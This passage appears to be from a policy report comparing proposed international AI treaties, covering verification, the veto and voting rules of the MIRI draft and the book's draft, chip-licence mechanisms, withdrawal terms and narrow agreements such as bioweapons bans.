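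Verification is also weaker for AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no test for harmful abilities that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also contrast nuclear infrastructure with AI advances made in "small laboratories and computing clusters". Some new methods do come from such places, but the largest training runs still need data centres that are hard to hide, so the nuclear comparison holds better for compute than for what a model can do.

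Finally, AI changes faster than states have usually negotiated treaties. The test-ban talks took 32 months, from January 1994 to September 1996. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given capability would halve four times in that period, so a cap proposed on the first day would be 16 times too high by the last. The NPT is reviewed only every five years. An AI treaty would need a technical body that could revise its limits within months, and governments would have to decide in advance which states could overrule that body.

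## Voting and veto rules in proposed AI agreements

No governments are negotiating limits on frontier AI, so the most detailed rules for such a treaty come from researchers. The two most complete drafts restrict almost the same things and differ mainly in who could block a decision.

### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. It would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also have to ban some research into better AI methods.

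A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would run the system from day to day. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would sit above it. The Council could act only if both countries agreed, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. The Council would appoint the Director-General and fund the regular budget.

Other members would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to it, so a country such as France or India might be bound by a change it had opposed. American and Chinese inspectors would have to give written approval for every run above 10²² operations in any member country. The MIRI researchers argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

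Russia and many universities could reach a compute limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, so states without a vote would often have a de facto veto. The MIRI researchers expect most of these states to join anyway, for security and access to permitted AI, and suggest sanctions against those that refuse.

### Tightening the limit, step by step

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 8 × 10²³ operations, which the draft allows, can do much of an AI researcher's work. The Director-General then wants to lower the ceiling to 3 × 10²³. The table shows where the United States or China could intervene.

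| Stage | Rule | Can one of the two stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the Director-General | Both must agree | Yes, by rejecting candidates likely to tighten limits |
| Ordinary change to the ceiling | The technical body proposes it | Yes, by veto |
| Emergency change, first 30 days | The Director-General can impose it at once | Unclear |
| Emergency change, after 30 days | It lapses unless the Council approves | Yes, by withholding approval |
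| A single run above 10²² operations | Inspectors from both must sign | Yes, either can stop the run |

The third stage is unclear because the draft keeps emergency changes in force for 30 days but also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body. If that veto applied from the first day, the emergency power would have little effect.

If China withheld its approval after 30 days, the ceiling would return to 10²⁴. The United States could still stop a Chinese company from training a model with 8 × 10²³ operations, because American inspectors would have to approve the run, and China could do the same to American companies. This makes a veto over the ceiling less dangerous, because the stricter state could still block runs that the laxer state's preferred ceiling allowed. But either government could also hold up harmless runs to win concessions on something else.

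A long deadlock would weaken the limit. If the research ban failed to slow progress in methods, and they kept improving at the rate the MIRI draft cites, then after two years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what had taken 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's R1.

Either power could also block a challenge inspection of itself, because the inspection would need the Council's consensus and the accused state would not have to abstain. This power is close to the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946. The permanent inspectors and each side's own intelligence services would partly compensate for this weakness.

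Any member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without a vote, from cyberattacks to military strikes, normally after trying sanctions and diplomacy. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured strike, though a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise. These rules would write the sabotage-deterrence proposal into a treaty.

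The United States would have the most obvious reason to refuse, since the MIRI researchers concede that it would give up its lead under their agreement. China would gain a vote equal to that of a stronger rival, but it would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Russia, India and France would object to rules that two other states could change without them.

The draft allows for offering such states seats on the Council, but every seat comes with a veto. If each member had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a change, independently of the others, a council of two would approve it 64 per cent of the time and a council of five only 33 per cent.

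Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign the agreement. The MIRI researchers suggest that it instead declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admit inspectors. Taiwan would then accept limits on its most important industry without having a vote on them.

### A council that could outvote both powers

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The treaty is an illustration, and its introduction disclaims expertise in international law. Many of its articles match those of the MIRI draft almost word for word, but it distributes power very differently.

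An International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats, and the other ten seats would go to states elected from different regions for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or removing the Director-General would need a two-thirds majority.

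In the example above, the Director-General could again lower the ceiling for 30 days. The Council would then seek consensus for up to 24 hours before deciding by a majority of those present and voting. If all 15 members voted, the ten elected members could lower the ceiling over the objections of all five permanent members. The five could not block the vote by boycotting it unless a sixth state also stayed away, because the quorum is ten.

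| Question | MIRI draft | Draft published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make an emergency limit permanent? | The United States and China together | A majority of the Council members voting |
| What does a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need? | Signatures from American and Chinese inspectors | No objection or request for more time from the agency within 30 days |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | The United States and China together | A majority of the Council |
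| Who receives information about declared runs? | The technical body, the United States and China | The agency alone, unless it finds a violation |
| Who must accept an amendment to the main text? | The United States and China | Every party |
| How are non-members treated? | No access to large numbers of AI chips; possible attack if they seek superintelligence | The same |
| How does a member leave? | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large chip clusters | The same |

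Under the book's draft, any party could block an amendment to the main text, but a majority could change the technical limits. This avoids the main drawback of copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty's amendment rule.

Neither draft has a clause on how many states must ratify, or which ones, before the treaty takes effect. Members would have 120 days from that date to move their chips into monitored sites, so a government that complied before its main rival had joined would take a large risk. Requiring the United States and China to ratify first would remove that risk, but it would give each country a veto over whether the treaty takes effect.

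Middle powers would probably prefer the book's draft because they could win seats on the Council and would have a vote in the annual conference of all parties. The United States would probably refuse it because states with hardly any AI industry could order American companies to stop training while losing little themselves. China would probably refuse it too, partly because it wants any global system to work by consensus. Russia, France and Britain would be guaranteed seats, but they are used to having a veto as well.

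### Putting the veto into the chips

Both drafts depend on governments obeying a decision they dislike. In *Part III* of a report series for the British research funder ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a technology that would make disobedience harder. Each advanced AI chip would carry an extra security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been used for, or block certain kinds of work.

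It could also require an operating licence, a digitally signed permission without which the chip stops working. If the licences expired regularly and several blocs of states had to sign each renewal, any bloc could disable much of the others' compute by refusing to sign. The number of signatures required would determine who had that power, as the table shows for three blocs, A, B and C.

| Signatures each chip needs | Who could switch off bloc A's chips |
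|---|---|
| All three | B or C, acting alone |
| Any two | B and C, acting together |
| Any one | Nobody, as long as A signs for itself |

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use such a veto often. They want it to give a lagging state the leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader got 65 and its rival 35. Suppose a mutual shutdown would cut the leader's outside option from 50 to 10 and the rival's from 20 to 5. If both believed the threat, the split would become 52.5 and 47.5. The rival gains because the leader has more running on its chips and would lose more from a shutdown.

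A narrower veto would cover only training runs for models more capable than any existing one, or large new deployments of existing models. It would do less damage if someone misused it, but it would be harder to build because the chip would have to detect these uses.

#### False alarms

Withholding a licence is much less dangerous than bombing a data centre, so governments might do it on weaker evidence. In a hypothetical case, monitors check 1,000 training runs a year, one of which is forbidden. They always catch the forbidden run but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the others. They would raise about 21 alarms, 20 of them false, so the chance that any one alarm was real would be just under 5 per cent.

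If the rival would lose 100 from a successful forbidden run, and about 1 alarm in 21 is real, its expected loss after an alarm is nearly 5. It would not risk an air strike if it might lose 40 to retaliation, but it might well withhold licences if it would lose only 3 by doing so. About 20 out of 21 times, it would be withholding them over a false alarm. A shutdown could be reversed within days, but the affected chips might also serve hospitals or air defence. Aarne and Petrie discuss a fallback that would let chips without current permission do a basic set of approved tasks, though they expect this to be very hard to build at first.

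#### Coercion

A state could also refuse to sign until it got what it wanted on trade or territory. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger mainly in a related scheme, in which all chips enforce a common set of rules that expires every few months. Every major state would have to sign new rules. If they failed to agree, a smaller number of them could extend the old rules, so one state could not shut everything down.

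That smaller number is difficult to choose. If one signature is enough, a state could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three blocs must sign, any two could threaten to withhold the extension unless the third gave way. Some would see this as an advantage, because it could force a bloc that leads in AI to share the benefits.

#### Chips outside the scheme

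Chips made before the scheme began would have no licence mechanism, and a government with its own factories could secretly make more chips without one. It could also claim that some licensed chips had gone missing. Refusing to license the missing chips would help only if nobody had broken the mechanism.

As one safeguard, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every 1,000 finished devices very closely. If a batch contained 1,000 sabotaged devices, inspectors would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. If it contained ten, the chance would be only 1 per cent. Ten devices are too few for a large training run, but even one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

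In the worst case, a state secretly learns to bypass the controls on its own chips, then refuses to sign the approvals that other states' chips need to run. It would then have the only working data centres. Aarne and Petrie concede that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. They think an agreement that only verifies what chips do would probably be more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could resume its own work immediately.

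#### Who would accept it

Aarne and Petrie also model when a state would keep such an agreement. They set the value of the existing balance of power at 1 and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. V is the value of winning, d is the chance that a renewed race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it does not pay if

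V × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as a side that cheats has less than about a 74 per cent chance of winning. The model treats the two sides as equal, but the United States and China are not. If American leaders thought they had an 80 per cent chance of winning, they would keep the agreement only if they put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. A working licence system would lower a cheat's chance of winning because the other side could switch off its data centres, but the leading state would first have to give its rival that power.

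The United States would therefore probably refuse, especially for chips that its armed forces use. China has little reason to trust the arrangement either, because requiring an American signature on every licence would bring back the dependence it tried to avoid by turning away H200 chips. Smaller states would worry that the large blocs could act together to disable their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one shared signature, but those states would then have to agree on when to use it.

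A leading state might instead make a weaker promise not to use AI to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, which could let it keep its lead. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states might reject this offer and press for real equality early, while their existing military and economic strength still counts. A promise about future weapons would also be extremely hard to check, since nobody knows which inventions might threaten a deterrent.

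### How exit terms affect willingness to join

Governments may also refuse to join an agreement they fear they could not leave. Finke argues that this concern matters more for AI than in most areas, since a government's view of the dangers and benefits could change quickly. He expects states to be more likely to break an agreement that takes away too much of their control.

A right to withdraw can determine whether a state joins an agreement. Suppose a state sees a 70 per cent chance that a limit will leave it 10 better off and a 30 per cent chance that the limit will prove a mistake and leave it 30 worse off. If it can't withdraw, the expected value of joining is 7 − 9 = −2, so it refuses. If it could withdraw early and lose only 5, the expected value would be 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and it would join. But the other members could withdraw too. If that reduced the limit's benefit from 10 to 2, the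 expected value would be 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the state would refuse again.

Earlier treaties set different terms for withdrawal. The United States could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with six months' notice, and did so in 2002 to build missile defences. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its members for about 14 years and required two years' notice. If one member gave notice, the treaty would end for all of them, so none risked being left bound while a rival built ships. Japan gave notice in 1934. None of the eight agreements or treaty systems Finke surveyed set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose.

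An AI agreement needs conditions for lifting its limits because most of its supporters want development to resume once it is safe. Finke compares several, some of which would create new vetoes. If members had to wait for a global AI project that included a particular state, that state could keep the limits in force by refusing to take part. A rule requiring a period without AI accidents would tempt opponents of AI to cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the risk more accurately, but a government could find it too cautious or too bold and might refuse to commit in advance to its decisions.

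Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end. They could also withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke's plan reverses the default in the MIRI draft, which has no end date. Under the MIRI draft, the more fearful of the two Council members could keep the limits in force indefinitely by refusing to loosen them, whereas the less fearful members under Finke's plan could end the limits by refusing an extension. A government that expects to gain from AI would find his plan easier to sign, while one that fears extinction would find it too weak. If unanimity looks unlikely, Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members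 decide, which would bring back the argument over who belongs to the group.

The exit terms of the MIRI draft and the book's draft seem likely to deter the states whose consent matters most from joining. A departing member would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment during its 12-month notice period. It would remain open to attack if it later seemed to be working towards superintelligence. A state that had never joined would be denied new chips and could also face attack, but it would not have promised to hand over what it owned. The more chips a state has, the more it would risk by joining, so the terms are hardest for the United States.

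This severity is justified because a member that could leave with its data centres intact might start a race within days. The MIRI researchers also mention stricter options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. But few governments would sign an agreement they could not leave unless they feared AI as much as he assumes.

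### The case for narrow agreements

The American government currently rejects the kind of body that both drafts would create. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, Arab News reports. He said the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and would stay ahead of China. His objection to a "globalist scheme" rules out the book's agency and probably MIRI's technical body, even with an American veto. His promise to stay ahead also rules out a two-state agreement with no international body if it would make the United States lose its lead.

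Narrower agreements could avoid both problems. One example is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council. It would not affect the American lead in AI, and each government could enforce it at home. States would also have little reason to hold out, because terrorists with engineered diseases would endanger any country that tolerated them.

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) called this an unexpected political opening and urged the convention's members to use it instead of dwelling on the details. Unlike Amodei's ban, Trump's proposal would use AI to check on weapons and includes no limit on AI itself.

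A ban on use would add little to existing law, since nearly every state has already promised never to develop biological weapons. It would reduce the danger more if it also required developers to test whether their models can help develop such weapons and to withhold the ones that can. China and companies that publish their models openly might object to that requirement. Governments could still disagree about which abilities are too dangerous, since much of the same knowledge helps to make vaccines.

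Checking equipment might be easier than checking models. Aarne and Petrie suggest building their security processors into machines that make DNA, to block the production of sequences from extremely dangerous pathogens. States could agree to this without giving anyone a way to switch off their data centres, although older DNA machines would remain in use.

Even a narrow agreement could be vetoed. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have introduced inspections. Finke notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, while Russia accuses the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. Because the parties decide by consensus in practice, Russia could block any inspection system that Washington designed, and Washington could block one that let Russia demand access to American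 laboratories. A ban that each country enforced for itself would avoid this dispute, but the other countries would have to trust that it was complying.

The MIRI draft includes a hypothetical sequence in which the United States and China start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two governments would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. Each could refuse any step, but refusing one would not undo the earlier ones.

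Supporters of a full ban have reason to worry about how long this would take. The MIRI researchers warn that delay lets chips spread and makes secret data centres more likely, so a limit might be harder to verify by the time both governments wanted one. They propose preparing now by recording where AI chips are and developing ways to check what the chips are doing. Either government could begin this work at home without the other's consent.
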